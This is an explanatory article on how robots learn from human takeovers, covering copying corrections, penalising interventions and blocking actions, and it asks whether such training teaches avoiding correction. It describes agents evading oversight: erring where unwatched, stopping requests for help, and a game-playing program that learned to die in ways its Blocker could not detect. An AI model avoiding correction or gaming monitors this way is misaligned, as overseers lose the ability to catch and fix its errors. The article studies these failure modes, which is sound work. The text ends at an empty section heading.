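# Training robots on human interventions, and whether it teaches them to avoid correction

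## What is a human intervention, and what can a robot learn from one?

In a human intervention, or takeover, a supervisor stops a running robot or replaces its action with another. The supervisor is usually a person with a joystick, a steering wheel or an emergency stop, though in simulations a program often stands in. Takeovers are meant to prevent accidents, but each one also leaves a record of what the robot was doing, when the supervisor intervened and what the supervisor did instead. Roboticists train robots on these records. Some methods teach the robot to copy the supervisor's corrections. Others penalize the robot for each takeover, deliberately training it to avoid correction. A robot can avoid correction by doing its job well, but it might also do so by hardly moving or by making mistakes where nobody is looking. The same concern applies to software agents built on language models,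 which people also supervise and interrupt.

Delivery robots that drive on pavements already work under this kind of supervision. Streeter (2026), in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, describes trained supervisors who stand by to step in when a Serve Robotics robot meets a complex or unexpected situation. Coco Robotics has relied on remote drivers, but Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported that its next model would operate without them. Such companies can also use takeovers as training data. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a Coco robot in 15 minutes from a person's takeovers, with no reward and no earlier training.

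### A robot drifts towards the road

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a pavement with the road on its left, choosing a speed and a direction at each step, five times a second. For twenty seconds it goes straight, and a remote supervisor watching through its cameras does nothing. Then the pavement dips for a driveway and the robot begins to bear left. Two seconds later, with a wheel almost over the kerb, the supervisor takes over, brakes, steers right for three seconds and hands back control. That makes 125 steps: 100 of driving straight, 10 of drifting left and 15 under the supervisor's control. These steps contain four different pieces of information, and the methods differ mainly in which pieces they use.

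The simplest information an intervention gives a robot is that a human took over, and when. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the supervisor considers some combinations of situation and action good enough, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves that set. It proves that, under this assumption, a robot can learn to stay inside the set nearly as well as its design allows from emergency-stop presses alone.

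The robot can also learn from what it did just before the takeover. The delivery robot's error began two seconds before the takeover at the kerb, but the record doesn't mark that step, so somebody has to decide how many earlier steps to label as bad. Spencer and colleagues, working with a one-tenth-scale model car, labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, about three metres of driving, because their controller planned 15 steps ahead. For the delivery robot, the same setting would cover all ten steps of drift but also mislabel five steps of good driving. A window shorter than ten steps would miss the start of the drift.

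The supervisor's corrective actions during the takeover show a way back from the kerb, but much less about how to avoid ending up there. The robot's software can also keep running in the background while the person steers, so that each of the 15 steps yields both the action the robot proposed (further left) and the action that took effect (right, and slower). Peng and colleagues store both actions.

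The supervisor does nothing for most of the episode. Spencer and colleagues interpret this inaction as limited approval, meaning the robot may have driven differently from how the supervisor would have, but not badly enough to justify a takeover. Peng and colleagues likewise treat actions the person didn't interrupt as compatible with what the person wants. Both interpretations hold only if the person was watching.

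### Policies, rewards and values

A policy is the learned rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. At the dip in the pavement, the policy might give a probability of 0.6 to going straight and 0.4 to bearing left. Researchers write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. The robot's policy before it learns from any takeovers is called its prior policy, and it often comes from demonstrations.

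In imitation learning, a robot learns from demonstrations by adjusting its policy until it is likely to act as a skilled driver would. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, uses a fixed set of recordings. A skilled driver seldom goes near the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there, and a robot that reaches the kerb through a small error tends to err again. Takeovers help because they supply corrections in the situations that the robot's own errors produce. Methods that collect expert supervision in this way are usually called *interactive imitation*. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides them by who starts the exchange: the algorithm may prompt an expert to label situations, the robot may request help, or the person may take control unasked.

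Peng and colleagues compared their robot, trained on human takeovers, with a behavioural clone trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration, as much as their own method used. In twenty trials of driving down an empty corridor, the clone succeeded in 25 per cent and the robot trained on takeovers in 100 per cent. When a person suddenly stepped in front, the rates were 60 and 100 per cent. The clone got stuck facing walls and made needless emergency stops. But the two robots also differed in their learning algorithm, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the takeovers.

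Reinforcement learning gives the robot a number, called a reward, after each step and adjusts the policy to maximize the total. The designer might give +1 for a completed delivery, or −1 for a takeover. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of −1 ten steps from now counts as −0.95¹⁰, or about −0.60.

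A value function estimates the discounted total reward that the robot can expect from a given situation, V(s), or from taking a given action there and then following its policy, Q(s, a). A penalty at the kerb therefore lowers the value of the robot's earlier move to the left. If that drift always ends in a takeover ten steps later, and there are no other rewards or penalties, bearing left has a value of about −0.60. If only half of such drifts end in a takeover, its value is −0.30, although the robot comes just as close to the road each time.

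The last distinction is whose behaviour the robot evaluates. During the episode, the policy drove for 110 steps and the supervisor for 15. On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour actually carried out, so drifting to the kerb looks as safe as it is when a supervisor can step in. Off-policy learning uses the same record to estimate the value of another behaviour, such as the robot's policy driving alone. Records of takeovers always contain a mixture of both drivers' behaviour, and *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a limitation of its approach because the learning algorithm has to cope with data from both.

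### Copying, penalising and blocking

One way a robot can learn from a takeover is by copying the correction. It treats the supervisor's 15 steps as a new demonstration and raises the probability of those actions in those situations. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trains its policy this way and leaves out the steps where the robot was in control. Most such methods retrain the whole policy. According to the overview in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some instead leave it fixed and learn a small adjustment to add to its output.

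Copying does not train the robot to avoid correction. Takeovers may well become rarer as the robot improves, but the training objective does not count them. Spencer and colleagues criticise copying for this reason, saying that a robot that only copies has "no explicit incentive" to stay where the supervisor is content. It could learn to swerve back from the kerb perfectly and still drift towards the kerb at every driveway.

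Penalising the behaviour that led to a takeover provides that incentive. Luo and colleagues use the simplest form, training the robot by reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. This explicitly trains the robot to avoid correction. The argument for it is that people recognise trouble more reliably than they resolve it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations. Penalising the takeover encourages it to avoid them, even if the driver reacted clumsily.

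Spencer and colleagues train their robot both to copy the correction and to avoid the steps flagged as bad. Their stated goal is for the robot to perform well enough that "the expert doesn't have to intervene", so their method is one of those that train against correction.

Peng and colleagues' method is harder to classify. They too want a policy that "minimizes human intervention", but their training discourages the overridden action without directly discouraging the takeover. While the supervisor is overriding the robot, the action the robot proposes gets a score of −1 and the supervisor's own action gets +1. A step that the supervisor leaves alone has no score of its own and takes on the discounted value of the best action at the next step. In the example, steering further left at the kerb therefore scores badly, but the drift that brought the robot there does not. As the equations stand,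 the drift can even inherit a good score from the supervisor's correction.

A related approach turns each takeover into a comparison, from which the robot learns to prefer the person's behaviour to its own. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered such comparisons from brief takeovers and report that their pavement robot drove more cautiously and needed fewer interventions. They also report that it kept its navigation skills, which is evidence that these changes were not merely the result of timidity.

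The remaining use of an intervention is to block a bad action without training on it. For example, a supervisor steers the robot away from the kerb, and the episode is not added to the training data. Automatic limits can also block actions. Streeter describes a rule-based guardrail that keeps Serve's robots within defined safety limits whatever the learned parts of the system output. Blocking alone doesn't teach the robot to avoid correction, because it doesn't change the policy.

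Even an intervention that isn't itself used for training can teach a robot to avoid correction if it affects something the robot does learn from. Suppose the delivery robot also earns a reward for arriving quickly. The takeover delays it by several seconds, which reduces its reward. If the robot trains on that lower reward, it can learn to avoid takeovers even though nobody set a penalty for them.

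### The mistake and the reaction

When the penalty works as intended, the robot makes a mistake, the supervisor takes over, and the robot learns to assign a lower value to whatever caused the mistake. But the robot receives the penalty for the takeover, which can also have other causes.

This is easy to see once one writes down what the robot maximises. Call the intervention rule q(s, a): the probability that the supervisor intervenes, given the situation and the robot's action. If each takeover costs 1, the robot learns to make the following sum as small as it can, on average:

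q(s₀, a₀) + γ q(s₁, a₁) + γ² q(s₂, a₂) + …

The sum has no term for the road, the kerb or the parcel. These affect it only through q, which depends on the habits of one person on one day. If q is high for drifting towards the road and low for everything else, a smaller sum means better driving. Luo and colleagues explicitly state a similar condition, that the choice of when to intervene has to correlate with how bad the robot's behaviour is.

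People's actual reasons for taking over are more mixed. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and tended to step in when progress stalled. A stall is sometimes an error, but a delivery robot waiting behind a pushchair has also stalled, and an impatient supervisor who drives it round in effect penalises it for waiting politely. Measured against a fully trained policy, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. The result may not hold outside simulation, but it counts against treating every takeover as evidence that the robot made a mistake.

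A takeover may also come before or after the error it is meant to correct. Many recent policies choose a short run of actions at once, and *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that the robot may have carried out part of an unsuitable motion before the operator can see where it leads. The same work shows operators a preview of the planned motion so that they can take over before the error happens. Supervisor and robot may also have different information. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by giving the human expert the full situation and the robot only its observations. If the supervisor swerves for a cyclist whom the robot's sensors never picked up, the robot is penalized for a step that was reasonable given those observations.

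Sometimes the person is at fault. After a Coco robot crashed into a bus shelter, the company denied any sensor malfunction and gave its remote operators more training, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. In other cases the robot has acted correctly, as when one of Serve's robots reports that it cannot get through and a remote supervisor guides it. Penalizing every human correction would penalize the robot for requesting help, and the easiest way for it to avoid the penalty would be to stop making those requests.

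When the robot makes a mistake and nobody takes over, it receives no penalty. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where the person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. A penalty for interventions needs an alert supervisor at least as much, since a drift that nobody notices earns the same 0 as good driving. Commercial operators are meanwhile assigning more robots to each supervisor. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, citing The Korea Times, reports that Baemin's robots in Seoul cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without intervention, and that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original figure. Over the same two years, the number of robots per operator rose from two or three to more than twenty. The company's explanation is that better robots need less watching, and this probably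 accounts for most of the change. But each robot now gets roughly an eighth as much attention as before, and a count of interventions cannot distinguish mistakes the robots stopped making from mistakes nobody was free to catch.

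## How does a robot learn by copying the supervisor's corrections?

Copying corrections began as a fix for behavioural cloning, in which one small error tends to lead to another. A robot that copies corrections learns nothing from a mistake that nobody catches, whereas if it were penalised for each correction, the uncaught mistake would count as good driving.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a cloned policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations a skilled driver meets, and the task lasts T steps. In the worst case, the first wrong action takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then spoils all T steps, a first mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

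ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

This bound grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) use the slightly looser bound T²ε in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, and point out that a clone's errors do grow at this rate on some tasks. At five steps a second, the delivery robot goes through 100 steps in twenty seconds. If it errs once in 10,000 steps, the bound allows one bad step in a 100-step journey and 100 in a 1,000-step journey.

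Recording more good driving does not fix this. Ross and colleagues trained a clone to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart could fall off. The clone did not improve as the human expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from the clone's mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program acted as the expert, the clone kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings did not show what to do when Mario was already pressed against an obstacle.

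Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels in the situations the robot itself reaches. The expert first performs the task, and the robot trains on the recording. Then the robot drives, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The robot retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. If the delivery robot drifts left at the dip in the pavement, the expert labels the dip and each step of the drift that follows, so the robot learns what to do at each point.

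Ross and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds of this, at least one of the resulting policies costs no more than the expert plus

u × T × ε + a constant

Here u is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes control from then on. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the error grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the error can again grow with the square of T.

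The proof relies on a result about learners that retrain on all the data they have seen. With a suitable measure of error, their average error approaches that of the best single policy for all the data, and at least one policy in the series must be as good as the average. But ε is now that best policy's error rate in the situations the robots reached, including unusual ones where the expert's behaviour may be harder to imitate. The linear bound therefore doesn't guarantee that DAgger beats a clone on every task. DAgger clearly beat the clone in the racing game, where the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

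### Letting the supervisor take the wheel

DAgger works better when the expert is a planning program than when it is a person. In its simplest form, the human expert has to steer while the robot drives, so the expert's steering has no effect on the robot's motion. In another form, control switches at random between the person and the robot from one step to the next, which the person feels as a lag in the controls. Kelly and colleagues argue that people need to see the effect of their actions to act well, and that both arrangements make the labels worse. Both can also be dangerous because a partly trained robot does some or all of the driving.

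Their alternative, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), lets the person decide who drives. Training starts with a behavioural clone. The robot then drives while the expert watches. When the expert judges that the robot has entered an unsafe situation, the expert takes full control, steers back to safety and lets the robot drive again. The software records the robot's observations and the expert's action at each step of the takeover, adds them to the original demonstrations and retrains the policy on all the data before the next round. Of the 125 steps in the delivery robot's episode, HG-DAgger would store the supervisor's 15 and discard the 110 that the robot drove, including the drift.

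HG-DAgger also estimates when the finished policy should not be trusted. The policy consists of several neural networks, and when their outputs differ widely, the situation is probably unlike the training data. Kelly and colleagues combine the variances of these outputs into one number, which they call doubt. The software logs the current doubt at the start of each takeover. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of the log, because those entries come from the policies most like the final one.

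This log is the only place HG-DAgger uses the fact that the supervisor objected. The policy never trains on the log, and HG-DAgger has no rewards, so it cannot give a takeover a negative reward. A robot that needs more takeovers gets more of the supervisor's actions to copy.

### The driving tests

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioural cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received the car's position, heading and speed, and its distance from the lane edges and from the next car in each lane. It then set the steering angle and speed. All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 steps of human driving, and each then received five more batches of about 2,000 human labels. HG-DAgger's last batch was smaller because by then the car seldom needed help.

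On eight simulated test layouts, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the person had control less of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect the apparent lag had begun to damage the labels, though they didn't test this directly.

The doubt threshold also predicted failures in simulation. The researchers started the trained car in comparable positions on either side of the threshold. Where doubt was high, it collided 12 times as often per metre and left the road 20 times as often. They suggested that a robot could use the threshold to hand control to a more cautious system, but left that for later work.

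They then repeated the comparison in a full-size car with a safety driver on board, but kept the obstacles simulated. A second driver, who could see the simulated road, gave the corrections through an extra steering wheel and pedals. Over five layouts, the clone had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21 per cent closer to the human's than DAgger's was, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Judging by the rates, the clone and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between one collision and none means very little. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further trials.

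### Recovering without avoiding

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues object to copying and prove that a policy trained only on takeovers can learn to imitate the supervisor's recoveries almost as well as possible, yet still perform "arbitrarily poorly" at avoiding the need for them.

The delivery robot's supervisor doesn't take over at the dip because nothing has gone wrong yet, so the corrections don't show the robot what to do there. The original demonstrations cover the dip, but evidently not well enough to stop the drift. The supervisor may even take over less often while the robot keeps drifting, if they learn to trust it to recover by itself.

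DAgger would not have this gap, because its expert labels every situation the robot visits, including the dip. HG-DAgger does without this complete labeling to make the supervisor's job bearable, so it loses DAgger's guarantee of a linear bound, which assumes every situation is labeled.

The proof shows only what can happen. On the one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues started with very bad policies and trained them to take a right turn. HG-DAgger learned to do it without colliding after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the human. Their own method, which also penalises the steps before a takeover, needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the human. A behavioural clone was still colliding after 1,680 steps. So copying recoveries did teach the car to keep clear of the walls, and it took less data than the method meant to improve on it.

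The likely reason is that this policy was very simple. It scored each possible path by four features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a correction beside one wall changed how it scored paths near every wall. A large neural network might not generalize as well from such a correction.

The car's driving supported the objection. After all its training, the HG-DAgger car weaved. Its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human's, by a measure of how fast the steering angle changed, and about 60 per cent jerkier than that of the car trained with penalties. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, so the car copied emergency steering and used it in ordinary driving.

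Later methods such as intervention weighted regression (IWR) and Sirius also train on the robot's own steps, but give extra weight to the human's corrections. Sirius gives little or no weight to the steps just before a takeover, so the delivery robot would copy its own straight driving but not its drift. This partly answers the objection, although the robot still gets no penalty for drifting.

### Asking for help

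HG-DAgger also requires somebody to watch the robot all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) considers this impractical when a few people supervise many robots, and has the robot request takeovers instead. The robot requests one when the situation is unfamiliar, again judged by disagreement within a group of policies, or when a learned estimate of its chance of finishing the task is too low. The second test is for familiar situations where a small error can cause failure, such as placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the objects around it. In a study with ten people, each of whom supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task, the robots performed 80 per cent better than with the next best algorithm.

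The supervisor sets a budget, for example help on 1 per cent of steps, and the software picks thresholds that about 1 per cent of past situations would have exceeded. With a fixed budget, a robot will tend to keep asking for help at a similar rate as it improves, so its number of takeovers is a poor measure of its skill even when the supervisor is attentive.

*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic et al., 2025) criticises fixed rates on the same grounds. In its system, a robot that is unsure shows the teacher what it plans to do. If the teacher approves, the plan becomes a demonstration. If not, the teacher supplies a better action or relabels the plan as a correct response to a different instruction. The software records approval as a reward of +1 and rejection as a reward of −1, but the robot does not learn to maximise these rewards. The system uses them to help set how unsure the robot must be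 before it asks, and to help choose which examples it practises most. Even an explicit rejection can therefore inform training without teaching the robot to avoid rejection. The method suits only robots that choose among ready-made skills such as grasping or pushing, because a person can't review a plan several times a second.

### Corrections at scale

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a fleet of two-armed robots on five tabletop tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 36.3 per cent of trials on average. The middle stage of training was copying corrections. The researchers ran HG-DAgger on up to 16 robots at once, pooling the operators' corrections to train one shared policy for each task, and average success rose to 81.0 per cent.

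The robot copies only some of the corrections. The software marks every recorded action as the robot's or the human's. Only stretches of about a second in which the human made every movement can serve as examples, and the episode must end in success. The software drops the first moments of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly, and in each training batch it ignores the examples that the policy fits worst. At this stage, training does not use the robot's own actions as either good or bad examples, and it does not penalize the takeover.

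Even so, copying corrections sometimes made the robot much worse at its task. On a stool-assembly task, the policy succeeded in 63.3 per cent of trials before it received any corrections and in 1.7 per cent after training on corrections from a single robot. Yu and colleagues suggest that it had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Another possibility is that the corrections, the only training examples at this stage, did not cover the parts of the task the robot already did well. With corrections from four or eight robots, the success rate rose to 80.0 per cent, but with sixteen it fell back to 63.3 per cent. One explanation the researchers offer for such limits is that people could not properly monitor and correct so many robots.

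The largest fleet, of 96 robots, learned without corrections. Operators only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The robots then imitated their own successful attempts, with extra practice on the moments that most resembled recent failures. Their success rate at packing the phone rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. Six human operators doing the same task by remote control averaged 75 per cent, with individual rates ranging from 25 to 95. A robot that copies only its own successes can become more reliable than such operators, some of whose errors it would pick up if it copied them.

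*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that learns from both corrections and outcomes. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People mark each episode as a success or a failure, and from these marks a value function learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. If it predicts 100 steps and then, ten steps later, predicts 85, the robot has gained five steps on the forecast. If it predicts 95 instead, the robot has lost five. Actions whose gain is above a threshold get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The model trains on all of them with the label as an extra input, which is always set to "positive" when the robot is working.

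The software skips this test for human corrections and labels them all positive, on the assumption that experts "always provide good corrective actions". But Amin and colleagues also write that even expert operators vary in quality and cannot teach finer points such as speed, so they rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not have tried.

Training on both the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of espressos it made, and of varied laundry items it folded, per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. But the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections. Without any corrections, the robot got 50 per cent faster at folding T-shirts and, after two rounds of practice, stopped folding a shirt with its collar facing down.

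The value function scores the robot's own steps before a takeover, so π∗0.6 can learn that a drift was a mistake, which HG-DAgger cannot do directly. The takeover itself adds no reward or penalty. Because the value function learns from episodes that include the human's help, it penalizes a mistake that the supervisor reliably repairs only for the time the repair takes.

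## How does a robot learn when each takeover counts as a penalty?

When each takeover counts as a penalty, the delivery robot loses reward for drifting towards the kerb, even if the supervisor corrects the drift well. Roboticists have tried several forms of penalty, which differ in what the robot loses when someone takes over and in how far back before the takeover its actions are penalised.

### Blocking an action and penalising it

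Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted a program to learn each of three Atari games without making a single serious mistake. They defined as catastrophes moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person watched the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe action to the game instead and replaced the game's reward with a penalty. The penalty therefore applied to the action the program had proposed, although the game never carried it out.

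Nobody can watch the many millions of frames such a program needs, so the researchers trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the game at full speed. In Pong and Space Invaders, it stopped every catastrophe, and the program still learned to play well.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the penalty alone would have been enough by training another program that received penalties but that nobody blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the program could earn in an episode, so that no reward could outweigh a catastrophe. This program caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

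In Pong, the program kept attempting catastrophes because continued training made it forget what it had learned. Even after mastering the game under the Blocker, it made about one attempt every 80 episodes while it was still learning. When the researchers froze its network, the rate fell to a quarter of that, and when they also made it always take its most probable action, the attempts stopped. Taking the most probable action without freezing the network did not help. During continued training, the probability that the network gave to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

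A program that avoids catastrophes stops producing examples of them, while training on the rest of the game keeps changing the same network. Eventually the program forgets how bad catastrophes are and has to cause another one to relearn it. A penalty for takeovers has the same weakness, because people take over less often as the robot improves. Storing old takeovers and continuing to train on them should help, and most of the later methods do this.

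In Road Runner, the program could die at the right moment to replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker recognised the usual way of doing this and prevented it. After 16 million frames, the program had learned to die another way, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level. As long as the game rewarded dying, the penalty deterred the program only from deaths that the Blocker could recognise.

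Supervision also became more expensive as the program improved. For Pong, the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. At first one frame in 166 showed one, and the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, so the work came to

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one frame in 100,000 showed one. Collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

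### Driving until somebody takes over

A takeover can be costly without any negative reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), a small electric car received a reward equal to its forward speed at each step, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. The total reward is then the distance driven before the takeover. The car used a discount factor of 0.9, so if it drove at a steady speed v and nobody ever interrupted it, its value would be

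v × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10v

A takeover reduces this to zero, so the car loses at most ten steps' worth of driving. Because standing still also earns zero, the car cannot do well simply by giving the driver nothing to correct.

The car practised on a 250-metre stretch of private road with one camera. When a second network compressed the camera images, the car learned to drive the whole stretch without a takeover after 11 episodes, or 15 minutes of training. With raw images, it trained for 35 episodes and still needed one takeover in the test. A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers.

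The safety driver sometimes had to end an episode for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as somebody else wanting to use the road. Kendall and colleagues therefore included an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. This is a simple way to avoid penalising a robot for takeovers it did not cause, but it relies on the driver to report the reason honestly every time.

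Kendall and colleagues name two weaknesses of their reward. The car may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. Takeovers also become rarer as the car improves, so it has less to learn from.

### Predicting where a person will take over

Pavement robots produce many more takeovers. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) recorded 17.4 kilometres of pavement driving over six hours, with 1,926 disengagements (their word for takeovers), or about one every nine metres. A person followed the robot with a remote control and took over when it hit or was about to hit an obstacle, or strayed into the street or a driveway.

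A network learned from these recordings to predict takeovers. It receives the current camera image and a list of future steering commands, and estimates the probability that a person will be in control at each step. The robot compares thousands of such lists and chooses the one whose probabilities have the smallest sum. Suppose the delivery robot is at the dip in the pavement, and the network predicts 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 for three steps straight ahead but 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90 for three steps to the left. The sums are 0.07 and 1.25, so the robot goes straight. It carries out only the first command, takes a new image and plans again.

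LaND also guards against the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues found. Half of the examples in every training batch end in a takeover, no matter how rare takeovers have become in the recordings.

Kahn and colleagues tested the robot on 2.3 kilometres of pavement that it had never seen, and it drove 87.5 metres on average before a takeover. A behavioural clone trained on the same recordings averaged 13.4 metres, and a version of Kendall and colleagues' learner averaged 2.0 metres. The last result is weak evidence about the original car, because Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the learner without its source code. They also gave it −1 for each takeover and 0 otherwise, instead of a reward for speed, and trained it on the shared recordings, whereas the original car had learned by trial and error.

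The robot also improved with practice on a separate 1.3-kilometre route. It averaged 101.2 metres between takeovers on the first drive and 218.3 metres after training on the recordings from that drive. The second figure partly reflects familiarity with the route.

These distances are easier to trust because LaND chose only the robot's heading, so the robot could not avoid takeovers by stopping. It could still have favoured places where the person was slow to react, but there were probably few of those because somebody walked close behind it.

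### Treating silence as approval

LaND learns from steps without a takeover as well as from those with one. In Expert Intervention Learning, Spencer and colleagues turn both kinds of step, and the correction too, into explicit constraints on a single function. This function, Q(s, a), gives the cost of each action in each situation, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. The constraints are:

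- For a step the supervisor left alone, Q(s, a) ≤ 0.
- For a step shortly before a takeover, Q(s, a) > 0.
- For a step under the supervisor's control, the supervisor's action must cost less than any other action.

With the 15-step window that Spencer and colleagues used, the delivery robot's 125-step episode yields 95 constraints of approval, 15 of disapproval and 15 of imitation. Each violation adds its size to the training error, so if the function gives an approved step a cost of 0.4, the error rises by 0.4. If the function gives that step a cost of −0.3, the error does not rise, and training does not push the cost any lower. The robot therefore learns to separate acceptable from unacceptable driving without ranking the acceptable kinds.

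Spencer and colleagues call Q an action-value function, but it doesn't equal an action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows, as an action-value function must in reinforcement learning. Every step in the window before a takeover receives the same label, and steps before the window receive no blame for that takeover.

The researchers also varied how readily the simulated supervisor stepped in, and the car learned best when this was set between the extremes. A supervisor that took over at the slightest fault had to do much of the driving and kept the car from making mistakes it would have learned from. One that almost never took over gave the car neither corrections nor demonstrations. In a separate racing game, the supervisor was a trained network that often scored similar-looking situations very differently. The robot learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, because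 it received both approval and disapproval for what looked like the same behaviour.

### Minus one before a takeover

RLIF replaces the window with ordinary reinforcement learning. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0, including the supervisor's own steps. The software keeps all of them, and the learner works out the blame for earlier steps by a calculation called a backup:

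value of an action = reward + γ × value of the robot's next action

Take a discount factor γ of 0.9 and suppose that the delivery robot's drift always ends in a takeover, with no further trouble after it. Working backwards from the kerb, the last three actions of the drift are worth:

- last action: −1
- the one before: 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9
- the one before that: 0 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81

The drift lasted ten steps, so the first move to the left has a value of −0.9⁹, or about −0.39. Going straight at that point leads to no takeover and has a value of 0. Training therefore makes the robot more likely to go straight at the dip, even though the supervisor took over only at the kerb and nobody labelled the dip as the start of the error.

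The penalty also slightly lowers the value of the good driving that comes before the mistake. If the robot still bears left at the dip with probability 0.4, the dip has a value of 0.4 × (−0.39), or about −0.16, and the last step before it has a value of about −0.14. This does no harm if the robot has no better way to get past the driveway. If it has one, such as a longer route, these lower values make that route look more attractive until the robot learns to handle the dip.

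The values change as the robot learns, because the backup uses the action the robot's current policy would choose next, which may differ from the recorded one. Suppose the robot learns to steer back one step before the supervisor would take over. The action previously worth −0.9 is then followed by a safe action worth 0, so its value rises to 0. The robot still drifts, but no longer receives a penalty for it. With RLIF, the robot therefore learns to avoid takeovers, and a supervisor who wants a wider margin from the kerb has to take over earlier.

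The robot uses the supervisor's corrections differently here than in HG-DAgger. It learns from them that no takeover follows steering right at the kerb, so it gives that action a higher value. If a clumsy correction soon led to another takeover, the robot would give that correction a negative value and learn not to copy it.

This method requires an off-policy learner because the recordings include actions chosen by the supervisor, the robot's current policy and its earlier policies. Luo and colleagues use an existing algorithm called RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which trains repeatedly on old and new recordings together, so old penalties stay in the training data after takeovers become rare.

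Performance depends heavily on the algorithm. When Luo and colleagues replaced RLPD with IQL, an algorithm designed to learn from fixed recordings, the average score on one simulated walking task fell from 103.8 to 38.5.

The calculation is least reliable at the moment of the takeover. The backup uses the value of what the robot would have done next at the kerb, but the recording contains only what the person did. The network has to estimate that value, and its estimate may be too high. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe real robots that kept returning to bad situations after repeated corrections. They attribute this to overestimated values, and name the gap between human and robot behaviour as one of several causes.

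Luo and colleagues first checked the method on a six-by-six grid, small enough that they could calculate every value exactly. The program had to follow one set route from corner to corner, and a simulated supervisor stepped in when it chose badly. Within 20 rounds of five episodes each, it had learned the right action at every point on the route. The learned values differed from the true ones because the program had learned what provoked takeovers and had never seen the rewards that defined the task.

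### Supervisors who judge better than they act

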